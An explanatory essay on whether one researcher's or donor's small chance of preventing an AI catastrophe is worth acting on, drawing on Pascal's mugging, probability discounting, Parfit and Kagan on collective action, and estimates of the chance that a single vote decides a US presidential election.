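# Can one contributor make a difference to AI risk? Arguments from collective action and voting

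## The objection that one person's chance is too small to count

AI safety is research and policy work to prevent harm from artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. People contribute through their careers or donations, many of them influenced by effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per hour or dollar. Some critics grant that the catastrophe would be terrible, but think a single researcher or donor is so unlikely to prevent it that trying makes no sense. Defenders often answer that a single vote is also very unlikely to matter, and that people still have good reason to vote.

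Critics usually borrow their terms from a puzzle in decision theory. The expected value of an act is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. On the standard account, a rational person picks the act with the highest expected value. This has the awkward consequence that a tiny chance of a large enough payoff outweighs a modest sure thing.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, named the resulting puzzle Pascal's mugging in 2007. The familiar version is a dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, *Pascal's mugging* (2009), in which an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet's contents at one happy day and puts the probability that the mugger can and will keep his promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days, so the expected return is 100 days in exchange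 for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet. If Pascal had been more doubtful, the mugger could have promised more. Philosophers call a decision Pascalian when it rests on a probability so small that acting on it seems unreasonable, whatever the stakes.

Dylan Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* adapts Pascal's mugging to a case closer to existential risk. A stranger in a pub tells Pascal's descendant that a secret organisation is about to release a deadly plague, and that a brewery that also makes vaccines will lose its electricity unless someone buys one more pint. The descendant gives the plague story a probability of one in a billion, and the pint's role in stopping it one in a million. Buying the pint therefore has a one in a quadrillion chance of saving ten quadrillion possible future lives, which is ten lives in expectation. In *Pascal's Mugging and AI Safety*, the programmer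 Bram Cohen seriously compares appeals for AI safety money to a stranded alien who needs $20 for repairs and promises untold riches afterwards. He objects partly that the forecasts of doom are speculation, and that one could speculate just as plausibly in the opposite direction.

### Baseline risk and the chance of making a difference

People who work on AI safety often answer that the risk is not tiny. In *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), the philosopher Petra Kosonen cites Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a hundred years, a probability too high to count as Pascalian.

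The philosopher Elliott Thornley (2026), in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*, uses a thought experiment to show why this answer fails. Suppose everyone knows that God will flip a coin at the end of time and send everyone to heaven if it lands heads, or to hell if it lands tails. A stranger in a dark alley offers to make the coin land heads if a passerby hands over his wallet. The passerby gives the stranger's story a probability of 1 in a bajillion, but the stranger points out that the coin will determine the fate of 10 bajillion people. When the passerby objects that this looks like a Pascal's mugging, the stranger replies that it can't be one, because the probability of hell is 50%.

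The reply is absurd, and arithmetic shows where it goes wrong. The baseline risk is the probability that the catastrophe happens if this person does nothing about it, here one half. The chance of making a difference is the probability that the outcome depends on what this person does. Write ε for the probability that the stranger is telling the truth. Paying lowers the probability of hell from 1/2 to (1 − ε)/2, a difference of ε/2 rather than ε because half the time the coin would have landed heads anyway. With ε at 1 in a bajillion and 10 bajillion people at stake, handing over the wallet saves five people in expectation, which is the kind of bargain that Bostrom's mugger offers. The baseline risk only limits how much anyone can lower the probability of the catastrophe, so a tiny baseline risk guarantees a tiny chance of making a difference, but a large one doesn't guarantee a large chance.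 If an act might also cause the catastrophe, the probability of that must be subtracted from the probability that the act prevents it, as Thornley agreed when a reader raised the point.

Another reader defended the people who cite the high risk. In that reader's experience, they are mostly answering a different worry, about whether society or the US government should take strong action, and both sides already assume that such action would work. Thornley accepted this. Citing the high risk answers the charge of mugging only with the further premise that, if the risk is high, whoever is deciding has a good chance of averting it. That premise is safe to leave unstated for a government, but it is what is in dispute for one person choosing a career. Thornley does think that an individual's chance is high enough, because almost anyone is within about four acquaintances of a president or the head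 of an AI company, but that is a separate claim that needs its own estimates.

### Leaving small probabilities out

Expected value already accounts for how small one person's chance is, because it multiplies the value of each outcome by its probability. To argue that the chance is too small to act on, a critic therefore also needs probability discounting, the practice of treating probabilities below some threshold as zero when making decisions.

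The idea of ignoring very small probabilities goes back to the eighteenth-century mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, and Kosonen collects several proposals for the threshold. The naturalist Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, the probability that a man of 56 dies within the day, which reasonable people disregard. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between a 47-year-old man's chance of dying in the next 24 hours and a 37-year-old's, because no one worries about that difference. Bradley Monton, a contemporary defender of discounting, thinks people may set their own thresholds within reason. His is about 1 in 2 quadrillion, close to the chance of tossing a fair coin fifty times and getting only tails. Buffon's figure is 200 billion times Monton's. Rethink Priorities' *An epistemic defense of rounding down* lists the arbitrariness of the threshold among the standard objections to discounting.

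There is also the matter of what to discount. Someone who ignores unlikely outcomes will refuse Bostrom's mugger, but has no quarrel with AI safety, since a catastrophe with a probability of 1 in 10, or even 1 in 1,000, clears all three thresholds. State discounting suits the critic better. It ignores unlikely states of the world, including the state in which one's own act is pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. Kosonen uses it to build what she calls the No Difference Argument. Her example is a donor with $10,000 for AI safety, who faces three possible states:

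| | Catastrophe regardless | The donation decides | Safety regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | about 0.001 | 1 in 10 billion | about 0.999 |
| Donate | catastrophe | no catastrophe | no catastrophe |
| Do nothing | catastrophe | catastrophe | no catastrophe |

The donation improves the outcome only in the middle column. A donor whose threshold is higher than 1 in 10 billion ignores that column, which leaves two states in which giving and not giving lead to the same result. The same $10,000 spent on malaria nets saves about two lives, so the donor should buy the nets, however many future lives depend on AI. Raising the baseline risk does not help the case for donating, because it moves probability from the right-hand column to the left-hand one and can leave the middle column as unlikely as before.

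This is the strongest form of the objection, and it doesn't depend on any resemblance between AI researchers and muggers. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen calls it the strongest of the three arguments she considers from small probabilities against longtermism, the view that the far future should dominate our most important decisions. But it depends heavily on where the threshold for ignoring small probabilities is set. One in 10 billion is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds, but it is 200,000 times Monton's. A donor who discounts as Monton does has no reason to ignore the middle column.

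State discounting also has technical problems. Any state becomes improbable when described in enough detail, so the rule needs a privileged way of dividing up the possibilities, and "does my act decide it?" is only one candidate. Comparing options two at a time by that question can also make preferences cyclical. Kosonen imagines a donor with a threshold of 2% who faces a 5% risk of an AI catastrophe and has three possible grants. The first lowers the risk to 3%. The second lowers it to 4% and saves one life now. The third goes to malaria, saving two lives and leaving the risk unchanged.

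The pure AI grant beats the malaria grant, because a two-point reduction in risk is just large enough to count. The malaria grant beats the mixed grant, because a one-point reduction is too small to count and the malaria grant saves two lives rather than one. But the mixed grant beats the pure AI grant, because it saves one more life and the donor ignores the one-point difference in risk, so the rankings form a cycle. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise procedure for discounting small chances leads either to cycles like this one or to the verdicts it was meant to avoid.

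### The asteroid

A critic could respond to these puzzles by looking for a better formulation of the rule, so Kosonen adds a reply that does not depend on its details. In Kosonen's example, an asteroid is heading for the Earth and will almost certainly hit unless it is stopped. Many defence systems could try to stop it, but each has only a tiny probability of success, and each attempt has some small downside. If enough of them try, one will very probably succeed.

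Suppose there are five million systems, each with an independent 1 in a million chance of hitting the asteroid. If all of them fire, the probability of at least one hit is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^5,000,000, or about 99.3%. Now suppose every operator applies Condorcet's threshold. One in a million is below it, so each operator ignores the possibility that their own shot matters, considers only the cost of firing, and doesn't fire. Every operator has followed the rule correctly, but the asteroid destroys a planet that they could almost certainly have saved by all firing.

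To avoid this, Kosonen argues, people who discount small probabilities must take other people's choices into account and ask whether the group has a non-negligible chance of making a difference. They might set their thresholds low enough that such disasters don't arise, or they might evaluate everyone's choices together and refuse to discount when the total chance is large enough. But if they do either for the asteroid, they must do it for AI as well. Kosonen estimates that $1 billion spent on AI safety would lower the probability of catastrophe by at least 1 in 100,000, assuming that the risk is 0.1% and the money removes a hundredth of it. So critics can't use a discounting rule to undermine work on existential risk unless the rule also gets the asteroid wrong, and nobody should accept a rule that does.

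The argument is less secure for AI than for asteroids. On these figures, the chance for AI is 1 in 100,000, which is above Condorcet's threshold but below Buffon's, so someone who ignores chances below Buffon's threshold could dismiss even the whole billion dollars. Kosonen intends the figures to be conservative. If the risk is instead 5%, which she reports as the median expert estimate, the same calculation gives 1 in 2,000, which is above both thresholds.

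The reply must not also justify paying Pascal's mugger, who could approach a great many people too. Kosonen answers that their chances do not accumulate. If the mugger has no magical powers, a million people handing over their wallets achieve no more than one. By contrast, the asteroid defences can fail separately, so trying more of them helps. AI safety work probably lies somewhere in between. Two research projects may fail for unrelated reasons, but if both depend on the same false assumption about how advanced AI will behave, both will fail.

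A comment on Thornley's post makes a similar case with wallets. If the stranger can collect a vast number of them, and all the payments together are certain to spare everyone from hell, then it is plainly better to make every payment, even though a worry about mugging would rule out each one on its own. The commenter applies this to AI safety, where ten thousand altruists would want to reduce the risk together. But the commenter also distinguishes between humanity assigning one more person to the problem and that person deciding to work on it.

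### Whose probability is it?

A reader of *Summary*, a digest of Kosonen's argument on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises that gap in a rejoinder. An asteroid operator can choose to fire or not, but cannot choose that everybody fires. Someone who judges acts by their effects on welfare compares the prospects of the available options, and the group's probability of success is not part of those prospects. Calculating it would mean looking at options the operator doesn't have, so the reader asks why it should affect the decision.

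Monton and Nicholas Smith, who both defend forms of discounting, say that one person should judge a series of similar choices together. This makes sense for seat belts. A driver who leaves the belt off because a single trip is almost certainly safe can reason the same way tomorrow, and over a lifetime the risk adds up. But this usual precedent for adding up small chances does not settle the operator's case, because the operator makes only one choice rather than the whole series.

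Kosonen mentions several ways to justify looking at the group. Groups may have reasons of their own, which pass down to their members, or a person may help to bring something about without making a difference to whether it happens. Rule consequentialists would tell each operator to follow the rule whose general acceptance has the best results, but the commenter objects that no one can choose which rules other people follow. Evidential decision theorists count what an act indicates as well as what it causes, and an operator who fires gains evidence that similar operators are firing too. Kosonen concedes that this fails where the evidence is weak. The commenter thinks it is too weak to matter unless one counts similar agents across a vast multiverse, which the commenter is inclined to do. Looking at the group also has odd results, such as that whether to fire at an asteroid could depend on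 how many strangers in distant galaxies face asteroids of their own.

The commenter has the stronger argument, but it supports the critic less than it seems to. If the group's probability is irrelevant to an individual's decision, state discounting cannot save the asteroid operators from the losing side of Kosonen's dilemma. The commenter allows that discounting may still be wrong for some other reason and is not much troubled by rules that would fail if everyone followed them, but most people will be more troubled by the asteroid case.

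A simpler response is not to discount small probabilities at all. Suppose an operator expects the other 4,999,999 systems to fire. The operator's shot is pivotal only if it hits and all the others miss, a chance of roughly 1 in 150 million. With eight billion lives at stake, firing still saves more than fifty lives in expectation and requires only a trivial sacrifice. The operator therefore has good reason to fire without considering what the group can achieve. Derek Parfit recommended this kind of multiplication for collective problems, including voting, in 1984. However, by the same reasoning, Pascal should still hand over his wallet unless he can find a fault in the mugger's offer other than its low probability.

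## Parfit and Kagan on small chances and shared effects

The advice to multiply a small chance by what is at stake comes from a chapter about large group efforts. People often say that in such efforts a single altruistic act makes no difference. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, argues that this is usually false, and describes five mistakes that people make in working out what one act is worth:

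1. They credit each contributor with an equal part of what the group achieves, which Parfit calls the share-of-the-total view.
2. They assume that only the effects of a single act can make that act right or wrong, and overlook what a set of acts does together.
3. They ignore very small chances, even chances of affecting a great many people or chances that people will take a great many times.
4. They ignore very small effects on very large numbers of people.
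5. They ignore effects on very large numbers of people that nobody could notice.

### Shares and differences

A natural way to defend a small contribution is to credit each contributor with an equal share of the total, so that if a thousand people avert a disaster, each gets credit for a thousandth of the result. Parfit uses a rescue case to show that this share-of-the-total view can favor the worse choice. Floodwater is about to drown a hundred miners, and four people standing on a platform would provide just enough weight to raise the lift and save them all. Four rescuers are available, and a fifth can either join them or go elsewhere and save ten other people alone. If the fifth joins, each rescuer's share is 100/5 = 20 lives, which is more than ten, so on this view the fifth should join. But the other four would save the miners anyway, so joining them saves 100 people in all, while going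 elsewhere saves 110. The philosopher Shelly Kagan (2011) gives a smaller version in *Do I Make a Difference?*, in which five people save 25 lives when four would have been enough. The fifth person's share is five lives, so the view would justify joining the rescue even if that meant letting someone else die.

Crediting each person with an equal share of the lives saved can also make a contribution look too small. Suppose only four people can reach a hundred others in danger, and the rescue fails unless all four take part. One of the four could instead save fifty people alone. Their share of the joint rescue is 25 lives, so on this view they should leave to save the fifty. But then fifty people would be saved instead of a hundred.

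One might repair the view by adjusting each person's share for their effect on everyone else's. In the mine, the fifth rescuer has a share of 20 lives but lowers the other four shares from 25 to 20, a total loss of 20, so the adjusted share is zero. In the other rescue, each person has a share of 25 and raises three other shares from zero to 25, so the adjusted share is 100. Four people then each count as saving the same hundred lives, so these numbers are no longer shares of the total. Each is the difference between what happens if the person acts and what happens if they don't, which is the measure Parfit recommends using from the start. By this measure, someone can belong to a group that achieves a great deal and add nothing to what it achieves.

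Parfit thinks an act can matter morally because of what a group does together, even if the act makes no difference by itself. If two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed, neither shooter makes a difference, but both act wrongly because together they kill. Likewise, someone may have a duty to help a group benefit others even if their own act benefits nobody. But Parfit holds that a person who believes the group is already large enough has no moral reason to join it. In one of his examples, altruists pour water into a cart for a thousand wounded men, and someone arrives with another pint when the cart is already full, so adding it would only make the cart overflow. The appeal to what a group does together therefore can't justify a contribution that the contributor knows to be redundant.

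### The vote and the reactor

The rescuers know exactly how many people the job requires. Voters don't, and Parfit uses voting to show what follows from ignoring small chances. Write *b* for the average net benefit to an American if the better candidate becomes president, and *c* for the costs of voting. Parfit puts the population at 200 million. For a voter in a large state that could go either way, he puts the chance of deciding the election at about 1 in 100 million. The expected net benefit of voting is then:

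(200,000,000 × *b*) / 100,000,000 − *c* = 2*b* − *c*

This is positive whenever *b* is more than half of *c*. If a trip to the polls costs the equivalent of $20, the better candidate only has to be worth more than $10 to the average American, and Parfit says that one must be "pretty cynical" to doubt it. The result depends on counting everyone's benefit, because a purely selfish voter would have to gain more than $2 billion from the election to justify voting. Parfit agrees that self-interest doesn't justify it. The result also depends on the 1 in 100 million chance, which Parfit took from several writers who agreed on it, while warning that it is difficult to estimate.

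Parfit rejects the view that it is always irrational to consider such tiny chances, though he allows that it may be when little is at stake. Perhaps nobody should worry about a one-in-a-million risk of a single death, but a nuclear engineer should consider the same chance of killing a million people. Engineers should also consider such a chance when the risk recurs. Suppose a hundred reactors each have a thousand components, and each component has a one-in-a-million chance per day of failing in a way that causes a catastrophe. In ten days the operators run that risk a million times. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe by then is about 63%.

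Parfit allows people to ignore most very small chances, but not those that might affect very many people or that people will take very many times. Repetition is the more persuasive reason because it makes the catastrophe likely, so even someone who discounts small probabilities should worry about the reactors if they add the risks together. A single small chance stays small however many people it might affect. Parfit says that when the stakes are very high, one should ignore no chance, "however small". Without some limit, that rule also favours paying Pascal's mugger.

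### Kagan's chickens

Kagan extends Parfit's reasoning from voting to collective problems in general. He defends consequentialism, the view that an act's results determine whether it is right. Consequentialists seem unable to condemn an act that changes nothing, even when many such acts together do great harm. Kagan thinks such cases can seem to arise in two ways.

In a triggering case, most acts of a given kind change nothing, but one that crosses a threshold causes the whole effect. For example, villagers can each take an extra fish from a lake without harm until one more leaves too few for the stock to replenish itself, and the population crashes. In an imperceptible-difference case, every act changes something, but by too little for anyone to notice. Kagan's example, adapted from Parfit, is a torture machine with a thousand switches, each of which raises the current too slightly for the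 victim to feel the difference.

Kagan treats buying a chicken as a triggering case. A butcher orders a new crate of 25 chickens after every 25 sales, and each order leads a farm to raise and kill 25 more birds. A customer who doesn't know how many chickens the butcher has sold has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order, and otherwise changes nothing. The expected effect of the purchase is therefore the suffering and death of one chicken (1/25 × 25), the same as if the butcher ordered one bird for each customer. With crates of 50 or 144, the chance would be smaller and the harm larger in proportion, so the customer doesn't need to know the crate's size to work out the expected effect.

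Strictly, the day's total matters, rather than the customer's place in the queue. If the butcher sells 150 chickens, every customer made a difference, because if any one of them had stayed away, the butcher would have ordered five crates rather than six. If he sells 67, nobody made a difference, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. A customer who has no idea of the total should think it as likely to be an exact multiple of 25 as to exceed one by any given number from 1 to 24, which again gives a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference.

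To put this generally, suppose that *n* people act, that their acts do a total harm *B* and a total good *g*, both written as positive amounts, and that one act triggers all the harm. Each person does *g*/*n* of good for certain and has a 1/*n* chance of causing *B*. The net expected value of each act is therefore:

*g*/*n* − *B*/*n* = (*g* − *B*)/*n*

Kagan writes the result as *g*/*n* + *B*/*n*, which is correct only if *B* is a negative number. If the total harm exceeds the total good, each act has a negative expected value, however large the group. The same reasoning supports contributing to a good cause if the group's benefits exceed its burdens.

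Kagan derives this figure from what the customer doesn't know, so it differs from the share-of-the-total view even though (*g* − *B*)/*n* is an equal part of the group's total. The figure no longer holds if the customer finds out. Kagan imagines a lobby group, the New Haven Friends of Chicken Consumption, phoning with proof that exactly 66 other people will buy chickens today. A 67th purchase would change nothing, so consequentialists have no objection to it, apart from side effects such as encouraging others to eat chicken. Kagan thinks such cases are rare, but his critics think ordinary knowledge often has much the same effect as the phone call.

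Kagan argues that the troubling kind of imperceptible-difference case is impossible. A torture machine's victim reports no pain when all thousand switches are off and agony when they are all on. If no switch changed how he felt, he would have to give the same report throughout. At least one switch must therefore make a difference, so the machine is a triggering case.

Julia Nefsky argues in *The Problem of Collective Impact* (2016) that in some collective cases a single act has no chance of making a difference. She has accused Kagan of dismissing the paradox of the heap, in which no single grain of sand turns a pile into a heap. Brian Hedden answers in *Consequentialism and Collective Action* that "painful" may be vague, as "heap" is, but "exactly as painful as" is not. If each state in a series were exactly as painful as the one before, the last would be exactly as painful as the first.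 Richard Yetter Chappell argues in *Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) that either many contributions each do a little harm or a few trigger a lot, and that the expected harm of contributing is about the same either way.

Hedden rejects Kagan's two general claims, that all collective problems are triggering cases and that expected value solves all triggering cases. Suppose that infinitely many people each have a switch, and everyone goes to hell if infinitely many of them flip theirs. There is a threshold, but no single person's flip can cross it. There may also be pairs of outcomes where neither is better but the two are not exactly equal, so a series of steps could lead to something worse even though no single step makes things worse. Hedden thinks that consequentialists can still reach the intended verdict in most real cases. Neither exception gives much support to doubts about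 the value of work against an existential catastrophe, because such a catastrophe involves finitely many contributors and either happens or doesn't.

### When the threshold is far away

A more damaging objection concerns the 1/*n* chance that Kagan assigns to each act. He in effect equates an act's marginal effect, what one more contributor adds, with the average effect, the group's total effect divided by its size. Mark Budolfson (2018), in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*, argues that people usually know too much to equate the two. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month and sells between 14,000 and 16,000 of them. A neighbour burns the rest. If Richard ever sells more than 18,000 in a month, he will print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, each purchase has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, which averages out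 to about one more shirt per purchase. But a customer who knows the sales record knows that there is almost no chance of being buyer number 18,001.

Suppose that monthly sales follow a bell curve centred on 15,000 with a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is then about 1 in 80 billion, and the expected effect of one more purchase is about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

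Budolfson thinks that meat production has similar slack, because wholesalers and supermarkets can sell surplus meat for dog food or animal feed. Even small buffers, if people can rely on them, make the chance of triggering a change nearly infinitesimal, as it is for a vote when one candidate has a secure lead. Any change might also be small. Budolfson argues that even if a purchase did move the price of cattle by a cent, it would barely affect how many animals ranchers raise.

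Hedden replies that buffers move thresholds further apart without removing them, and that a less likely trigger usually sets off a larger change. A slightly lower price may not change this year's herds, but lower profits can discourage new ranchers and shrink later budgets. Richard's customer also has information that real shoppers lack. Hedden doubts that even industry experts could say roughly where the long-run thresholds for chicken are, so a shopper can know that buffers exist without knowing that the threshold is distant.

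Chappell, in *Nefsky on Tiny Chances and Tiny Differences* (2020), adds that Budolfson's argument requires other people's behaviour to be predictable. Someone who is thinking of giving up meat for moral reasons has reason to suspect that others are too, and a social movement can push demand far outside its usual range. A customer of Richard's might think there is a 1% chance that the slogan is about to catch on, in which case any sales figure from 10,000 to 30,000 is equally likely. That raises the chance of hitting the threshold to about 1 in 2 million and the expected effect to 1/400 of a shirt. Almost all of this effect comes from the possibility that past sales are a poor guide. It is about 40,000 times the earlier figure but still far less than one shirt.

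An act's expected harm can be below the average and still outweigh its benefit. Hedden points out that if a chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of a hundred chicken dinners, a purchase that causes a hundredth of that suffering in expectation does more harm than good. Budolfson is right that the existence of a threshold does not by itself imply a chance of 1/*n*. But his critics need only show that the chance is large enough given the stakes, and that depends on the case.

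Hedden largely agrees with Budolfson about voting. Citizens can learn from polls roughly how close an election is, and when it isn't close, the chance of casting the decisive vote may be too small to justify voting. In a tight race with a great deal at stake and an obviously better candidate, consequentialism may still require people to vote. Voting is an unusual collective problem because voters know far more than shoppers do about how far they are from the threshold. Chappell also separates the size of the chance from doubts about which candidate is better, since those doubts would be just as serious for someone certain to cast the deciding vote.

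### Too weak or too strong

Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, grants that one person's act has some chance of making a difference, and asks whether expected value then gives sensible verdicts about two drivers. Ms. Lavish takes her SUV out for fun on most Sundays, as one luxury among many. Ms. Green lives frugally but occasionally drives to the woods to hike. A single drive might push emissions past a point that causes a flood or a storm, but if the driver stayed at home, the rest of the world would cross the same point a fraction of a second later. That delay could alter the weather, but it is as likely to make a storm milder as to make it worse. Nefsky finds that a drive could otherwise matter only if global emissions happened to peak exactly at such a point.

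That chance may be so small that Lavish's enjoyment outweighs the expected harm, and then her drive is not wrong on climate grounds. Or it may be large enough to make her drive wrong, but then Green's drive is wrong too, if the two trips produce the same emissions and enjoyment. Nefsky finds both conclusions implausible. The conclusion about Green is mainly a problem for a theory of what people are obliged to do. Someone who only wants to know whether a contribution is worth making can accept that Green's drive does more expected harm than good without blaming her for it. But they still have to consider that the chance may be too small for the expected harm to outweigh the enjoyment.

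Nye, Youngman and Williams (2024), in *Strategic collective action and the proportionality of reasons to expected benefits*, think both halves of the dilemma have good answers. They also argue that, other things equal, a reason to contribute must be stronger when the contribution's expected benefit is greater. Otherwise nobody could explain why spending an evening helping to organise a union is better than spending it arguing with hostile strangers on social media.

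They support this with an example of Nefsky's. Two starving hikers stand by a vending machine that sells granola bars for $4 and gives no change. One passer-by has a $5 bill, another has $10, and a third has a quarter. The machine gives three bars for either $15 or $15.25. The third person would take part in buying the food by adding the quarter, but has little or no reason to add it. Nefsky agrees, so even a leading critic of the expected-value reply does not think taking part in a successful effort is enough reason to contribute.

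### What a discounter can accept

Neither Parfit nor Kagan proves that people should maximise expected value. Chappell (2021), in *Parfit's Ethics*, defends the method with the example of a 0.002% chance of saving a million lives. This is worth twenty lives in expectation, and Chappell thinks that ignoring it would be as bad as ignoring twenty certain deaths. If people took many such gambles, each would save twenty lives on average. That is a good reason to take the gamble for someone who expects to face many of them, but someone who will face only one will almost certainly save nobody, and may ask why the average should matter. Kagan acknowledges that he assumes the appeal to expected utility and that it might be questioned. He also notes that most of the acts he condemns in triggering cases do no harm.

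State discounting directly challenges that assumption, because it ignores the unlikely state in which one's own act is pivotal. It doesn't affect the case of the butcher's customer, whose 1 in 25 chance is too large to ignore. But if the butcher ordered ten million chickens after every ten million sales, a purchase would still cause one death in expectation, and a customer who ignored chances below one in a million would see no reason to refrain. Under Kagan's formula, each act has a negative expected value however large *n* is, but a discounter ignores the harm once 1/*n* falls below the threshold. Parfit's voter has a 1 in 100 million chance of being pivotal, which is far below Buffon's and Condorcet's thresholds but well above Monton's.

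Chappell, in *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), argues that buffers do not create a conflict between the individual's interest in doing good and the group's. If too few people are likely to cooperate to get past the buffer, their effort is as pointless for the group as for each member. Discounting small chances can create that conflict, as with Kosonen's asteroid operators, who each ignore a small chance of success that together they could make nearly certain.

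Parfit's reactor example comes closest to an argument against discounting small chances, because engineers who ignored the small risk from each component would soon cause a disaster. But as with seat belts, someone who discounts small chances can add up the risks that one team controls and still ignore a tiny chance that one person will take only once.

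## How likely one vote is to decide an election

Parfit took his figure of 1 in 100 million from other writers and warned that the chance was hard to estimate. Statisticians have since estimated it from election forecasts. *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?* (Gelman, Silver and Edlin, 2009) does this for the 2008 US presidential election.

Americans elect their president state by state. Each state has a fixed number of electoral votes, nearly every state gives all of them to whoever comes first there, and a candidate needs a majority of the 538 to win. So one person's vote decides the election only if the winner needs that person's state and the state is tied:

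chance of deciding the election = chance that the winner needs the state × chance of a tie there if so

The words "if so" matter because states' votes tend to shift in the same direction. If the vote in solidly Republican Wyoming were tied, the Democrat would be winning the country in a landslide and wouldn't need Wyoming.

Gelman and colleagues simulated the election 10,000 times, using a forecast based on polls up to 24 October, about a week before the election. For each state, they counted how often its electoral votes could decide the election, given the results in the other states. In those simulations, they calculated the average and spread of the state's popular vote margin and fitted a bell-shaped curve. They took the height of the curve at a margin of zero as the chance of a tie, because exact ties are too rare to count reliably in 10,000 simulations.

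Large states are more likely to be needed for an Electoral College win but less likely to be tied. California had an 18% chance of being needed and, if it was, a 1 in 100 million chance of a tie. New Hampshire had less than a 1% chance of being needed but, if it was, a 1 in 70,000 chance of a tie.

Averaged over all voters, the chance that one vote would decide the election was 1 in 60 million. It was about 1 in 10 million in New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, and lowest in the District of Columbia. *Odds are 1 in 60M one vote can decide election* (Borenstein, 2008) gives more exact figures for the four states.

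| Place | Chance that one vote decides the election |
|---|---|
| New Mexico | 1 in 6.1 million |
| Virginia | 1 in 7.9 million |
| New Hampshire | 1 in 8 million |
| Colorado | 1 in 9.9 million |
| Ohio | 1 in 32 million |
| California | about 1 in 560 million |
| Utah | 1 in 5 billion |
| District of Columbia | 1 in 500 billion |

The lowest estimates are much less reliable than the highest. Gelman and colleagues used a curve with thick tails, which allows for some shocks that didn't show up in the polls. With an ordinary bell curve, Ohio's figure would hardly have changed, but the District of Columbia's would have fallen from 2 in a trillion to 5 in 10^85.

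The chance also depends heavily on how close the race looks. Borenstein reports that the national average rose to 1 in 12 million when the researchers raised McCain's numbers everywhere. Gelman (2016) applied the same method to the race between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump and put the chance at 1 in a million in New Hampshire and Colorado.

### Why a tiny chance can be enough

*Voting as a Rational Choice* (Edlin, Gelman and Kaplan, 2007) explains why Parfit's kind of calculation can still justify voting in a very large electorate. As the electorate grows, the chance that one vote decides the election shrinks. But for a voter who cares about other people, the benefit of electing the better candidate grows, because the result affects more of them.

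The two effects roughly cancel out because the chance that one vote decides the election falls only in proportion to 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of voters. Suppose a million people vote, and forecasters expect each of two candidates to get between 47% and 53%. That leaves about 60,000 possible vote counts. If they are all equally likely, the chance of a tie is 1 in 60,000. A coin flip would otherwise settle the tie, so a vote that breaks it changes the winner half the time, and the chance of changing the winner is 1 in 120,000. With ten million voters and the same forecast, there are 600,000 possible counts and the chance is 1 in 1.2 million. The chance falls only tenfold because forecasts don't become more precise in percentage terms when more people vote.

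If a third of the population votes and the better candidate is worth $10 to each citizen, an election with a million voters affects three million citizens and has $30 million at stake. A 1 in 120,000 chance of securing that is worth $250. With ten million voters, $300 million is at stake and the chance is 1 in 1.2 million, which is also worth $250. A selfish voter who would gain $10,000 if the better candidate won gets an expected 8 cents or so from voting in the smaller election and less than a cent in the larger one. But someone who values a stranger's dollar at a tenth of their own still has reason to vote if it costs them less than $25.

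These figures assume a close race. In 2008 there were about 300 million Americans, so if the better candidate's victory was worth $10 to each of them, the average vote was worth $50 and a vote in New Mexico almost $500. The effect on the result can still justify voting in New York, California and Texas, where the chance was closer to 1 in a billion, if the stakes are high enough. Gelman and colleagues say voters there would need some other reason, but a trip to the polls that costs $20 is worthwhile at those odds if the better candidate is worth more than about $67 per citizen, which isn't an outlandish amount for a presidency.

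Someone who discounts small probabilities as Buffon or Condorcet did will still see no reason to vote, even in New Mexico. But by the study's estimates, an organiser who got 1,000 more supporters to the polls there would have had about a 1 in 6,000 chance of swinging the election, which is above both thresholds. So such a person could have good reason to spend a week getting other people to vote but no reason to vote themselves, which is an awkward result.

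### Voters as coins

Other writers have reached very different figures by treating each voter as an independent coin toss. The lawyer John Banzhaf assumed in 1965 that the coins were fair. Under that assumption, *How Much Does a Vote Count?* (Gelman and Katz, 2001) gives the chance of a decisive vote among *n* voters as about 0.8/√*n*, which is much higher than 1/*n*. With the 122 million voters of the 2004 presidential election, the chance is about 1 in 14,000.

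The philosopher Jason Brennan used the same model in *The Ethics of Voting* (2011), but gave each voter a 50.5% chance of choosing the leading candidate. The chance of a decisive vote then falls below 1 in 10^2,659. Even if the better candidate's victory were worth $33 billion, a vote for that candidate would be worth far less than a trillionth of a cent.

Half a percentage point matters so much because its effect compounds over millions of votes. In a tie, every vote for one candidate can be paired with a vote for the other. With fair coins, the probability of getting a particular pair is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With Brennan's coins, it is 0.505 × 0.495 = 0.249975, which is 0.9999 times as large. A tie among 122 million voters needs 61 million pairs, and 0.9999 multiplied by itself 61 million times is about 1 in 10^2,656.

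The model treats a polling figure as if it were almost exactly right. When 122 million independent coins each have a 50.5% chance of landing heads, the share of heads typically differs from 50.5% by less than 0.005 percentage points. Real forecasts are often wrong by a percentage point or more, because whatever changes one person's mind changes other people's too. Barnett (2020) points out in *Why You Should Vote to Change the Outcome* that the model makes upsets practically impossible. Even with only 500,000 voters, it gives a candidate polling at 49.5% less than a one in a trillion chance of winning or tying.

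Banzhaf's version errs in the other direction because it assumes that every election is evenly balanced. Gelman and Katz note that it predicts too many close results in large states, and so wrongly implies that the US system gives voters in those states the most influence. In past presidential elections, voters in small states were more likely to be decisive.

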